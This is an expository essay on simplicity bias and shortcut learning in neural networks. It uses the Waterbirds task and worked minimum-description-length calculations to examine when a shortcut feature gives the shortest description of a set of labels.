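# Simplicity bias as the reason compression favors shortcut features

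## Shortcuts, short descriptions and the argument that links them

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to settle on simple functions when more complex ones fit the data as well or better. Many researchers think it explains why very large networks predict well on new data when they could have memorized their training data. Researchers also use it to explain why networks often learn shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. One explanation is that a shortcut is often the shortest way to describe the answers in a training set, so a learner that compresses them will end up with it. If this explanation holds, it challenges the philosophical idea that a pattern is real when it allows a shorter description of the data.

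### Water birds and their backgrounds

The usual example comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), in which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a set of photographs for a network to sort into water birds and land birds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as water birds, and all other birds count as land birds. They cut each bird out of its original picture and pasted it onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs show a water bird on land.

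The *label* of a photograph is the answer the network should give, here "water bird" or "land bird". A *feature* is a property of the photograph that could help to predict the label, such as the shape of the bill or the color of the background. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, so experimenters tend to use half-artificial images whose features are easy to pick out.

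Two rules predict the labels well on the training photographs. One uses the bird, and the other uses the background, which by construction gives the right label 95% of the time. The bird rule is the *intended rule*, the one that the task's designers want a network to learn and that keeps predicting the labels when conditions change, such as when a duck crosses a lawn. The background rule is a *shortcut*, a rule or feature that predicts the labels in the training data but not under the conditions that the designers mean the task to cover.

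New photographs made in the same way do little to separate the two rules, because the water birds are still mostly on water. Separating them takes a *test under changed conditions*, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Sagawa and colleagues put half of the test birds of each kind on the wrong background and scored the four combinations of bird and background separately. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, until it classified every training photograph correctly. Its average test accuracy, with the combinations weighted as in the training set, was 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst combination was 60.0%. When they stopped training early, the average was still 93.8%, but accuracy in the worst combination was 6.7%, close to the zero that a network using only the background would score.

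Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which rule somebody wanted the network to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each distinguished the stars from the moons in the training pictures. The network learned position. Most people would pick shape, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

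People also choose which changes in conditions to test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes a version of the bird test that also shifts the mix of species within the rare combinations. Most of the rival methods, including ones built to resist the background shortcut, lost a good deal of accuracy on it.

Researchers still have no single formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list three competing definitions in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. Geirhos and colleagues' definition, which fits the bird task, is a feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the distribution shifts. Others define a shortcut as a feature whose link to the label is not causal, or as one that small adversarial changes to the input disrupt.

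Li and colleagues then offer their own definition, which compares two features inside a given model. A network that classifies birds by the background gives different answers for two photographs of the same kind of bird on different backgrounds. The labels agree, so the background scores −1. The same network gives one answer for two different birds on the same background. The labels differ, so the bird scores +1. The background is a shortcut relative to the bird whenever its score is the lower of the two. Half the gap between the scores measures the bias, which is 1 for this network and 0 for a network that goes by the bird. On this definition, a misleading feature that a network never picks up is not a shortcut for that network, whereas on the distribution-shift definition it still is.

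### Predicting as compressing

Suppose two people both have the 4,795 photographs, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the photographs don't help predict the labels, she needs 4,795 bits, one for each label. She can use fewer if both people have the same predictor, a program that takes a photograph and assigns a probability to each label. They agree on short codes for labels the predictor makes likely and long codes for unlikely ones. The ideal code length for a label with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits.

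A label takes 1 bit to encode when the predictor gives the true label a probability of 0.5, so a predictor that only guesses saves nothing. It takes about 0.0145 bits at 0.99 and about 6.6 bits at 0.01, so confident mistakes add many bits. Fractions of a bit make sense because the sender codes many labels in one message. A hundred labels at 0.99 each take about 1.45 bits together. Anyone can also turn a code for the labels into a predictor by giving labels with shorter codes higher probability. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, note that cross-entropy, which standard training minimizes, is this same sum of code lengths.

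The receiver can't decode the message without the predictor, though, so a *two-part code* also counts the bits needed to describe the predictor. Its length is L(H) + L(D|H), the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data given the hypothesis. For the birds, the hypothesis might be "water behind, water bird", and the second part then corrects its mistakes. A predictor that gives the background's answer a probability of 0.95 uses about 0.29 bits per label on average, or about 1,370 bits for the whole set, against 4,795 for the bare list. A lookup table of all the labels would leave nothing to correct, but the table itself takes 4,795 bits. The intended rule, if it made no mistakes, would also leave almost nothing to correct. It would give the shorter code as long as describing birds took fewer than about 1,370 bits more than describing water, a threshold that grows with the size of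 the training set.

*Minimum description length* (MDL) is the principle of choosing the model whose two-part code for the data is shortest. Peter Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates it with curve fitting. Given ten scattered points, a ninth-degree polynomial passes through all of them, but stating its coefficients takes many bits. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to list. MDL picks something in between, perhaps a cubic with small errors. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a survey of the theory behind the method, presents the principle as a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two adequate explanations.

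All of this needs a way to measure the length of a model. The most general one is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs an object. Grünwald's example is a sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001. A one-line program can print it, so its complexity is low. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence, because the program has to contain it.

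No program can find the shortest program for every object, so in practice people replace Kolmogorov complexity with cruder codes that they can compute. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Switching between general-purpose languages changes that length by at most a constant, which hardly matters for long sequences but can determine which model gives the shortest description of a small dataset.

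MDL is a method that a person can adopt, whereas *simplicity bias* is something researchers observe in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure of adjusting a network's weights a little after each small batch of examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of sorting white swans from bears. Color separates almost all the examples with a simple boundary. Shape is more accurate because it also distinguishes polar bears from swans, but it needs a complicated boundary. A network with a simplicity bias uses color. Shah and colleagues also object that this literature had left "simple" vague, and they measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. Counting bits instead might rank features differently.

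### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. Learning to predict labels amounts to finding a short code for them.
2. A shortcut that fits the training set is often shorter to state than the intended rule. "Water behind, water bird" takes fewer bits than an account of bills, feet and feathers.
3. Trained networks favor short descriptions.
4. So they adopt the shortcut.
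5. If compressibility marks what is real, the shortcut counts as real.

Steps 1 to 4 are claims about learning that experiments can support or undermine. Step 5 adds a philosophical premise. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a pattern as real when it allows a description of the data shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, and the background rule meets this criterion on the training photographs.

Few people dispute step 1 for the labels, since it restates what −log₂ *p* means. The gap is that a complete code must also describe the network. Cross-entropy penalizes badly predicted labels but not the length of the network's description, so a network can minimize the standard training loss and still compress the data poorly.

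Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, defend steps 1 to 4 together. They open with the bird task and treat training as a search for the shortest two-part code, with Kolmogorov complexity as the ideal measure of a model's length. However, they limit step 2 to a certain amount of data, because a rule is encoded only once, while a shortcut's mistakes add bits with every further example. Beyond that amount, they expect a network to move to the intended rule, and with much more data it may abandon that rule for complicated cues specific to the settings the data came from. They also expect a network already trained on other material to reach the intended rule sooner, because its weights already hold part of it. The ResNet50 in the bird experiment had that advantage and still reached only 60.0% in its worst combination.

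Geirhos and colleagues give a reason to doubt that length is the right quantity in step 2. They compare shortcut learning to the way speakers save effort by saying "plane" for "airplane", but add that ease of speech depends on more than word length. Similarly, how easily a network learns a rule depends on its architecture, training data, loss and optimizer. In the stars and moons example, a fully connected network sorted the images by position, a shortcut that the design of a convolutional network would have ruled out. A rule that is easy for one network to learn may therefore be impossible for another, however short it is when written as a program.

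Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) are the strongest advocates of step 3. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, they argue that networks have an intrinsic bias under which the probability of a function *f* is proportional to 2^(−K(*f*)), where K(*f*) is the function's complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. They describe this as one of several biases that networks probably have.

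Abudy and Well's group reject step 3 for ordinary training. They took small networks that already solved a set of formal-language tasks exactly and trained them further. With the usual penalties on the size of the weights, or with none, the networks moved away from the exact solutions. When the objective penalized the length of the network's description, the solutions tended to survive, sometimes in shorter form. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, accept that typical networks favor simple functions but attribute this to the ReLU, a function that each unit applies to its input to turn negative values into zero. When they replaced it with other functions, the networks learned more complex solutions and did better on several kinds of task. If they are right, step 3 describes a popular network design and does not follow from learning in general.

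Shah and colleagues provide evidence for step 4. They built datasets with several predictive features and found that networks used only the simplest and ignored the rest. Their result is in one way too strong for the compression argument. The networks relied on the simplest feature even where the complex ones predicted the label better, whereas a learner that minimized total code length would switch to a better predictor once the gain in accuracy outweighed the longer description. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also supports step 4, with a proof that in a simplified model of training, and under a stated condition on the two features, the network learns the misleading feature faster than the intended one in the early stages. The proof covers only the speed of learning, which may go together with shortness of description.

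Li and colleagues reach a different result about the training procedure. In their model, gradient descent on the whole training set favors the shortcut, while the usual small-batch version favors the intended feature. Their analysis makes the strong assumption that the network already contains separate parts for the two features. Their result is also hard to reconcile with that of Shah and colleagues, whose networks favored the shortcut when trained with small-batch methods.

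Some evidence supports the premise behind step 5. In *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks*, Abudy, Lan and colleagues (2023) trained a memory network on noisy copies of small images of digits, with an objective that counted the length of both parts of the code. In the run they illustrate, the stored images matched the clean originals except for two grey pixels, so the shortest description found there was very nearly what had produced the data. Grünwald nonetheless rejects the inference that a short description is a true one. He calls the preference for simple models at small sample sizes a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false, and he denies that it rests on a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. He expects the strategy to give good predictions of future data from the same source, but a photograph of a water bird on a lawn comes from a different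 source. According to Grünwald, Jorma Rissanen, who developed MDL, held that there is no "true state of nature" for a model to match, only models and data. Rissanen could therefore accept that the link between lakes and water birds is a genuine regularity in those 4,795 photographs without accepting any claim about birds themselves.

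## When a shortcut is the shortest description of the labels

Whether a shortcut gives the shortest description of a set of labels depends on how many labels there are. The description includes the rule only once, but the number of bits needed to correct the rule's mistakes grows with the number of examples. Marty and colleagues express this as a formula, which can be used to calculate how large the training set must be before the intended rule gives the shorter description.

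### The expected cost of a model

The number of bits that a two-part code spends on the labels depends partly on luck, because one set of photographs may contain more ducks on lawns than another set from the same source. Marty and colleagues remove the luck by averaging over all the sets of *N* examples that the source could produce. The labels then take *N* times an average number of bits per label, c(*p*). If stating the model *p* takes L(*p*) bits, the expected length of the whole message is

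L(*p*) + *N* × c(*p*).

The average c(*p*) is the sum of two parts. The first is the number of bits per label that would remain even for a model that gave the true probabilities, for instance because some photographs are too blurred for anyone to be sure of the bird. The second is the excess that the model adds by giving probabilities that differ from the true ones, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first part is the same for every model, so which message is shortest depends only on the number of bits needed to state the model plus *N* times its excess.

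On a graph with *N* along the bottom, each model is a straight line that starts at the height L(*p*) and rises by c(*p*) with every example. The shortcut's line starts lower. If it also rises faster, the two lines cross at

*N*\* = (L(intended) − L(shortcut)) / (c(shortcut) − c(intended)).

The numerator is the number of extra bits needed to state the intended rule, and the denominator is the number of bits that rule saves on each label. The shortcut gives a shorter description than the intended rule as long as there are fewer than *N*\* labels.

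### A 40-bit shortcut and a 2,000-bit rule

Suppose that the background rule takes 40 bits to state and is right 95% of the time, while the bird rule takes 2,000 bits and is right 99% of the time (the lengths are invented for illustration). Encoding the labels then takes about 0.286 bits per label with the background rule, the figure rounded to 0.29 earlier, and 0.081 with the bird rule. The bird rule takes 1,960 more bits to state but saves about 0.2056 bits per label, so it gives the shorter total description only when there are more than about 1,960 / 0.2056 ≈ 9,530 examples.

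| Number of examples | Listing the labels | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 bits | 54 bits | 2,004 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 326 bits | 2,081 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 2,904 bits | 2,808 bits |
| 100,000 | 100,000 bits | 28,680 bits | 10,079 bits |

With 1,000 examples, the background rule gives a message less than a sixth as long as the bird rule's. The bird rule's message is even longer than a plain list of the labels, and it stays longer until there are about 2,180 examples. With 10,000 examples the bird rule gives the shorter message, but only by 96 bits. For the 4,795 bird photographs described earlier, the message would be 1,413 bits with the background rule and 2,387 with the bird rule. A learner that minimized description length would therefore use the background, and the designers would need about twice as many photographs to change that.

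The number of examples at the crossover is proportional to the extra bits needed to state the intended rule. If the bird rule took 20,000 bits, which may well be closer to what recognizing a bird from its pixels requires, the crossover would come at about 97,000 examples. The crossover also rises, increasingly steeply, as the shortcut's accuracy approaches the bird rule's. With the bird rule at its original length, a background that was right 90% of the time would lower the crossover to about 5,050 examples, and one that was right 98% of the time would raise it to about 32,300. At 99%, the bird rule's own accuracy, there would be no crossover. Collecting more photographs is therefore less effective against a more accurate shortcut.

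### Shortcuts that are never wrong in training

The argument that compression favors shortcuts is strongest when the shortcut makes no mistakes on the training data, because the labels then need no bits beyond those that state the rule. In this case, more data of the same kind never makes the intended rule the shorter description. If the intended rule also makes no mistakes, both lines on the graph are flat, and the shortcut is 1,960 bits shorter whether there are ten thousand examples or ten million. If the intended rule is wrong 1% of the time, perhaps because somebody mislabeled a few birds in a way that happens to match the background, each extra example widens the gap by 0.081 bits.

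*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "shortcut" only for a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two rules, so a learner that follows MDL may well choose the shortcut.

One example is a learner that has to recognize strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains every string of 0s and 1s up to four characters long, and only 01 and 0011 fit the description. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" labels the whole training set correctly, and it can be shorter than a program that counts the 0s and compares them with the 1s. But it rejects 000111 and every longer string that it should accept. Repeating the same short strings in training wouldn't change which program is shorter. Adding longer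 strings would eventually favor the counting program, because each additional even length adds another string to the list while the counting program stays the same.

In another of their examples, the task is to decide whether two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. In every positive training example they are opposite, and in every negative one they lie on separate rings. Checking whether the points are connected gives the right label for every training example, and it is easier than measuring the distance around the ring. Position likewise predicted every training label in the pictures of stars and moons from Geirhos and colleagues.

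A well-known mathematical guarantee for short rules doesn't prevent this. Yang and colleagues state it for data in which some rule gets every label right. If a code for rules is fixed in advance and a rule of *b* bits fits all of *N* independently drawn examples, then with 95% confidence the share of new examples that the rule gets wrong is at most (*b* × ln 2 + ln 20) / *N*. Few rules have short descriptions, so a bad one is very unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck.

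If a 40-bit shortcut and a 2,000-bit intended rule both fit the same 10,000 examples, the formula gives an error rate of at most 0.31% for the shortcut and at most 13.9% for the intended rule. The shortcut's stronger guarantee is correct because it applies to new examples from the same source as the old ones, and the shortcut does predict the labels on those. The guarantee doesn't cover examples from other sources, such as a picture of a duck on a lawn.

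Since more data of the same kind can't help, the remaining option is to change the other part of the formula, the description length of each rule. Yang and colleagues do this by limiting what a model can read. They compared language models that see all of their written working on a problem with models that see only the part for the current subproblem. A model that sees everything may learn to copy a number from elsewhere in the working because that number always equaled the answer in training. A model that can't see the number can't use this rule, so they treat the rule's description length as infinite for that model.

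Both designs solved nested arithmetic expressions almost perfectly when the working was no longer than in training. On longer working, accuracy fell sharply for the models that saw everything, while the models with the restricted view stayed accurate until the working was several times longer than in training. The equivalent for the birds would be to remove the background before training. That requires somebody to know in advance that the background is irrelevant, which is what the designers hoped the network would learn.

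### How few exceptions are enough

When a shortcut is sometimes wrong in training, each exception adds bits to the description of the labels. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey, describes a message in which the sender states the rule, tells the receiver to apply it to every input, and then lists the examples whose labels need correcting, such as numbers 2, 7 and 14.

*Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (2016) gives the number of bits needed to list the exceptions. Stating how many there are takes log₂(*N* + 1) bits, since the number can be anything from 0 to *N*. Stating which examples they are takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose that many examples from *N*. An intended rule with no exceptions also needs log₂(*N* + 1) bits to state that the number is zero, so this term cancels in the comparison. In the running example,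 the shortcut stops being the shorter description once identifying its exceptions takes more than 1,960 bits.

With 10,000 examples, 305 exceptions (about 3%) are enough to make the intended rule the shorter description. With 100,000 examples 188 are enough, and with a million only 138 (about one in 7,200). The required number falls as the set grows because each exception takes more bits to identify in a larger set. It also depends heavily on how much longer the intended rule is than the shortcut. If the bird rule took 60 bits instead of 2,000, two exceptions among 10,000 photographs would be enough. With only 1,000 examples and a 2,000-bit rule, no number of exceptions would be enough, since the sender could list all the labels in 1,000 bits.

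Counting exceptions this way gives nearly the same totals as the per-label averages used above. According to *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025), the two methods differ by at most log₂(*N* + 1) bits, or about 13 bits for 10,000 examples.

A shortcut that is almost never wrong differs sharply in theory from one that is never wrong, but the two may be impossible to tell apart in practice. A shortcut that fails once in 10,000 photographs has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes in a set of 1,000. The formula favors the intended rule only after about 1.3 million photographs. With 100,000 photographs, it would still favor the shortcut, just as it would favor a perfect one.

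*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier version of a similar idea, without counting the bits in the rule. It examines why larger networks sometimes rely on shortcuts more than smaller ones do. The paper argues that a network that uses the shortcut has to memorize the exceptions, and one that uses the intended feature has to memorize whatever that feature gets wrong. Large networks can memorize either set, and the paper proposes that they tend toward the solution that needs less memorizing. Small networks can't memorize the exceptions, so they have to learn the intended feature if training gives those exceptions extra weight.

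A shortcut can give the shorter description of the labels because it has fewer exceptions, even if it is no simpler as a rule. The experiments in "An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" (Sagawa et al., 2020) fit this account. Networks were trained to tell blond hair from other colors in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut. The narrowest network made mistakes in training, but on the combination of hair color and gender it handled worst, it got only 25.6% of the test photographs wrong. Networks wide enough to fit the training set perfectly got more than 60% wrong on their worst combination. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, the intended feature and the shortcut had the same form and differed mainly in noise, which had a hundred times more variance in the intended feature. Neither feature was obviously shorter to state, but large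 models still used the shortcut.

The same work found that removing data helped. When most of the examples on which the shortcut worked were removed, leaving less than 5% of the data, a large model did about as well on its worst group as a small model trained on everything. This is consistent with the crossover formula, in which larger sets favor the intended rule, because the formula assumes that the share of exceptions stays fixed. Removing examples that agree with the shortcut raises that share, so the shortcut needs more bits per label. That increase can favor the intended rule by more than the loss of examples hurts it.

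### Too little data and too much

The third description in the table above, the bare list of labels, is the shortest when there are few examples. Listing 50 labels takes 50 bits, while even the 40-bit background rule takes 54 with its corrections. With these figures, the list is shortest for up to 56 examples. A network that has memorized its training labels has in effect stored such a list. Marty and colleagues call this the "rational" solution when there are too few examples to justify the bits needed to state any rule. By rational they mean that it minimizes description length. The list doesn't help classify a new photograph, and they add that probably no learning algorithm can offer guarantees with so little data.

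In the first of two scenarios, Marty and colleagues compare a simple shortcut with a more complex but more predictive intended rule, as in the case worked out above. The crossover occurs at a minimum amount of data, which they label N_min. This minimum rises with the difference in complexity between the two rules and falls as the intended rule's advantage in accuracy grows.

Their other scenario uses data from several *environments*, which are sources or settings within which the link between a shortcut and the label is fixed. For example, the bird photographs might come from two archives. In the larger one, which supplies 95% of the pictures, water birds are always on water and land birds always on land. In the smaller one, the backgrounds are reversed. Predicting the label from the background alone amounts to assuming that every photograph comes from the larger archive, so it is right 95%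 of the time.

Suppose the two archives used different cameras, and a model can recognize the camera from faint traces in the image. The model can then map backgrounds to labels one way for the first archive and the opposite way for the second. If it identifies the archive correctly 99.5% of the time, it gets 99.5% of the labels right without using the bird, compared with 99% for the bird rule. The corresponding model in Marty and colleagues' theory uses all the information in the image, including the bird, and averages its predictions over the environments the image might have come from. It predicts the training data as well as any model can, but it takes many bits to describe.

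Suppose the camera-reading model takes 12,000 bits, 10,000 more than the bird rule. It needs about 0.045 bits per label, about 0.035 fewer than the bird rule, so its description becomes the shortest once there are more than about 283,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, the total is 10,079 bits for the bird rule and 16,541 for the camera-reading model. With a million, the totals are 82,793 and 57,415. The bird rule is therefore the shortest description only between roughly 9,530 examples and a maximum, N_max, of about 283,000. Outside that range, a learner that compresses ideally would do something the designers didn't want.

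The range of dataset sizes at which the bird rule is the shortest description can be empty. If the camera-reading model took less than about 340 bits more to state than the bird rule, it would overtake the bird rule before the bird rule had overtaken the background. The ideal learner would then go straight from the background to the camera. The range can also have no upper limit. N_max exists only because the bird rule is sometimes wrong in training, so another model can predict better. If the bird rule made no mistakes in training, the camera-reading model could not predict better, and no amount of data would favor it.

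The harm from exceeding N_max depends on how the data change afterward. Marty and colleagues' theory covers changes in the proportions of the environments. If the designers tested on equal numbers of photographs from the two archives, the background rule's accuracy would fall to 50%, but the camera-reading model's would stay at about 99.5%, because the camera still indicates which archive a photograph came from. The camera-reading model would do worse on a third archive whose camera was absent from its training data.

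Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can protect against complicated cues of this kind. This is true of their ideal learner, but it is hard to apply because a designer would need to know roughly where N_max lies. That requires estimating how accurate the intended rule and its rivals are, and how many bits it takes to describe each one. A designer who could separate the rules well enough to measure these quantities could probably remove the camera traces instead.

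### What the calculation leaves out

The crossover of 9,530 examples is an average, and the actual point varies between training sets. As *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* (2009) sets out, MDL selects the longer model exactly when its gain in log-likelihood (the bits it saves on the labels) exceeds its extra description length. That saving depends on how many exceptions the training set happens to contain. If the two rules make mistakes independently, the standard deviation of the saving near the crossover is about 111 bits, or about 540 examples, so the switch could easily come at 9,000 examples in one sample and 10,000 in another.

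The number of bits needed to state a model isn't fixed either, because more data makes it worthwhile to state each adjustable number more precisely. *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* reports a theorem by Rissanen that, for a model with *k* adjustable numbers estimated from *N* examples, not knowing those numbers in advance adds about (*k*/2) log₂ *N* bits on average. For a hundred numbers, the addition grows by about 166 bits between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. This delays the crossover when the intended rule has more adjustable numbers than the shortcut, but it doesn't prevent it, because a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any rising straight line.

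For neural networks, the choice of code adds further uncertainty. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that a two-part code for a network has to round the weights to some precision, and that the choice of precision changes the balance between the bits for the model and the bits for the data. They also note that two-part codes are generally longer than they need to be. Even ordinary classification has no standard method, and *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* notes that MDL has been extended to it in various ways. Under all these choices, there is a crossover as long as the shortcut needs more bits per label, but its position depends on the code, so a figure such as 9,530 means little unless the code is specified.

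Marty and colleagues also assume that each candidate model uses only one feature. A real network might use the background for most photographs and the bird in doubtful cases, and near the crossover such a mixture could be the shortest description. They acknowledge this limitation, and they observed that trained networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a jump.

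Partly learned versions of a single feature can matter a great deal. Suppose a crude version of the bird rule, based only on the outline of the bill, took 300 bits and was right 97% of the time. It would give a shorter description than the background from about 2,830 examples onward, and the full bird rule would give the shortest from about 15,000. The learner would stop relying on the background far earlier than a comparison between the background and the full bird rule suggests. Whether such a short approximation exists depends on the task, and a shortcut may also have refinements that take few bits.

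The last assumption is that the learner finds the shortest description. Marty and colleagues' L(*p*) is relative to a learning algorithm, since an algorithm may have built-in knowledge about the task that makes some models short to describe and others long. This flexibility makes it easier to fit the theory to real networks, but the description lengths must be measured for each kind of network. In small networks trained on colored digits, the preferred feature changed at data sizes close to those Marty and colleagues had calculated. The formula includes no training procedure, so it doesn't rule out a network that still relies on the background after 100,000 photographs because its training never led it to the bird.

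## What makes one feature simpler than another

Step 2 of the argument is that a shortcut is often shorter to state than the intended rule. Checking this on a real task requires a way to measure how simple a feature is. Researchers have proposed several measures. Most of them rank color as simpler than shape, but their rankings differ in harder cases, so the choice of measure matters.

### Program length and network size

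Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, apply Kolmogorov complexity to features, which they call cues. They define a cue as a rule that gives the probability of each label for each input, over a given set of inputs. Its complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the labels with an error below a small threshold δ:

K(cue) = the smallest K(*f*) among models *f* whose loss is below δ.

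Nobody can compute this minimum, so Scimeca and colleagues simplify it by counting weights instead of bits and searching only among versions of one image network, ResNet20, with wider or narrower layers. A cue's complexity is then the number of weights in the smallest version that gets more than 99% of the training labels right.

In DSprites, a set of pictures of simple shapes on a black background, networks needed about 1,200 weights to memorize the color labels, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. None of the networks tested could memorize the orientation labels, so orientation needs more than 273,000.

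To find out which cue networks rely on, they built a training set in which the cues always vary together, so that any one of them predicts every label. They then tested the networks on mismatched combinations. A small blue triangle, for example, might be in class 1 by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by color. A fully connected network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer (a design that processes an image as a sequence of patches) all classified almost entirely by color. The ResNet20 also used size, shape and orientation to a lesser extent, in that order, which is also their order from simplest to most complex. The match is suggestive, but two random rankings of four cues would agree one time in 24.

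In photographs of faces, all three network designs relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. None of these cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used an unlisted cue, and a measure of simplicity can't rank a cue that nobody has identified.

The weight count depends on the set of inputs, the error threshold and the network design. It can also differ greatly from the length of an ordinary program for the same feature. A few lines of code can find the angle of an ellipse by computing the direction in which its pixels spread furthest, so the weight count for orientation may largely reflect how poorly a ResNet20 suits that task.

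### The shape of the function

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in its decision boundary, and they build features for which this count is exact. In the simplest, positive examples lie to the right of zero on a line and negative examples to the left, so one cut separates them. In a *k-slab* feature, positive and negative examples alternate over *k* separate bands, so separating them takes *k* − 1 cuts. A noisy version of the one-cut feature spreads 10% of the examples at random around zero. It still needs only one cut, although that cut gets 95% of the labels right. The measure therefore separates a feature's simplicity from its predictiveness.

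The number of pieces depends on the data, including how they represent the world, and not on any network. A circular boundary takes many straight pieces if the inputs are horizontal and vertical positions, but one cut if an input is the distance from the center. Counting the pieces isn't feasible for photographs. Shah and colleagues join pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks, and treat the digits as the counterpart of the one-cut feature and the vehicles as the counterpart of the slabs.

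Morwani and colleagues define a network as having simplicity bias if its output depends only on a low-dimensional projection of its input. Such a projection consists of a few weighted sums of the input values.

The most recent of these measures comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*. They take two inputs from the data, such as two photographs, and blend one into the other in small steps. They record the network's output along the way and fit a curve to it. The curve is a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family in which the polynomial of degree *k* swings *k* times between −1 and 1. If c_k is the weight on degree *k*, the *effective degree* of the curve is

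the sum over *k* of |c_k| × *k*,

which they average over many pairs of inputs. An output that moves steadily from −1 to 1 has an effective degree of 1, and one that follows the polynomial with four swings has an effective degree of 4.

Effective degree depends on the data used for the two ends of each path. When Zhang and colleagues used random noise instead of real images, the measure tracked generalization slightly less well. Using a different family of polynomials made little difference.

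They also added a penalty on effective degree to the training objective. When they fine-tuned one pretrained model on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the penalty raised its average accuracy on five test sets with changed conditions from 44.0% to 45.3%. Pushing a network toward simpler functions therefore doesn't always push it toward shortcuts. But they report that the penalty may fail when the simpler features are easier to exploit but less useful for robust generalization, which is the situation the compression argument describes.

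### The area above a learning curve

Marty and colleagues needed the description length of a rule as a network learns it, and they obtained it from *prequential coding*. The sender and receiver share the photographs, as before, and also a learning procedure, which includes the network's design, its starting weights and the training method. The sender encodes the first label with the untrained network. Both people then train the network on that label and use the result to encode the second label, and they continue in this way, so that a network trained on the first *i* − 1 labels encodes label *i*. If p_i is that network, the *prequential code length* is the total number of bits:

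L_preq = the sum over *i* of −log₂ p_i(y_i | x_i).

The sender never transmits the network, but the receiver ends up with it by repeating the training. The message therefore amounts to a description of the labels and of the network together. To separate the two, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have taken if the final network p_N had encoded them all. The remainder is the description length of the network:

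L(p_N) ≈ the sum over *i* of [−log₂ p_i(y_i | x_i) + log₂ p_N(y_i | x_i)].

A network's description length is the area between its learning curve and the curve's final level, on a graph of bits per label against the number of examples. Suppose a network uses 1 bit per label on the first 100 examples, 0.5 on the next 900 and 0.2 on the next 9,000, and then settles at 0.1. The total is 100 + 450 + 1,800 = 2,350 bits. The final network would have needed 1,000 bits for the same 10,000 labels, so its description length is 1,350 bits. The last 9,000 examples account for 900 of those bits, because even an excess of 0.1 bits per label adds up. A network that used 1 bit per label on the first 50 examples and then settled at 0.3 would have a description length of only 35 bits.

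Because retraining after every label would take far too long, Marty and colleagues retrain only at certain training-set sizes, spaced increasingly far apart, and use each network to encode the whole block of labels that follows. They measure one feature at a time, using images in which they have shuffled the other features so that only that one can predict the label. The result depends on the whole learning procedure, including the starting weights.

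### Decodability and availability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined networks before any training. A network with random weights still turns an image into activity that contains information about the image. A feature's *decodability* is how accurately a simple classifier can recover it from that activity. In the image networks AlexNet and ResNet-50, color was the most decodable, followed by shape and then texture. Color was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

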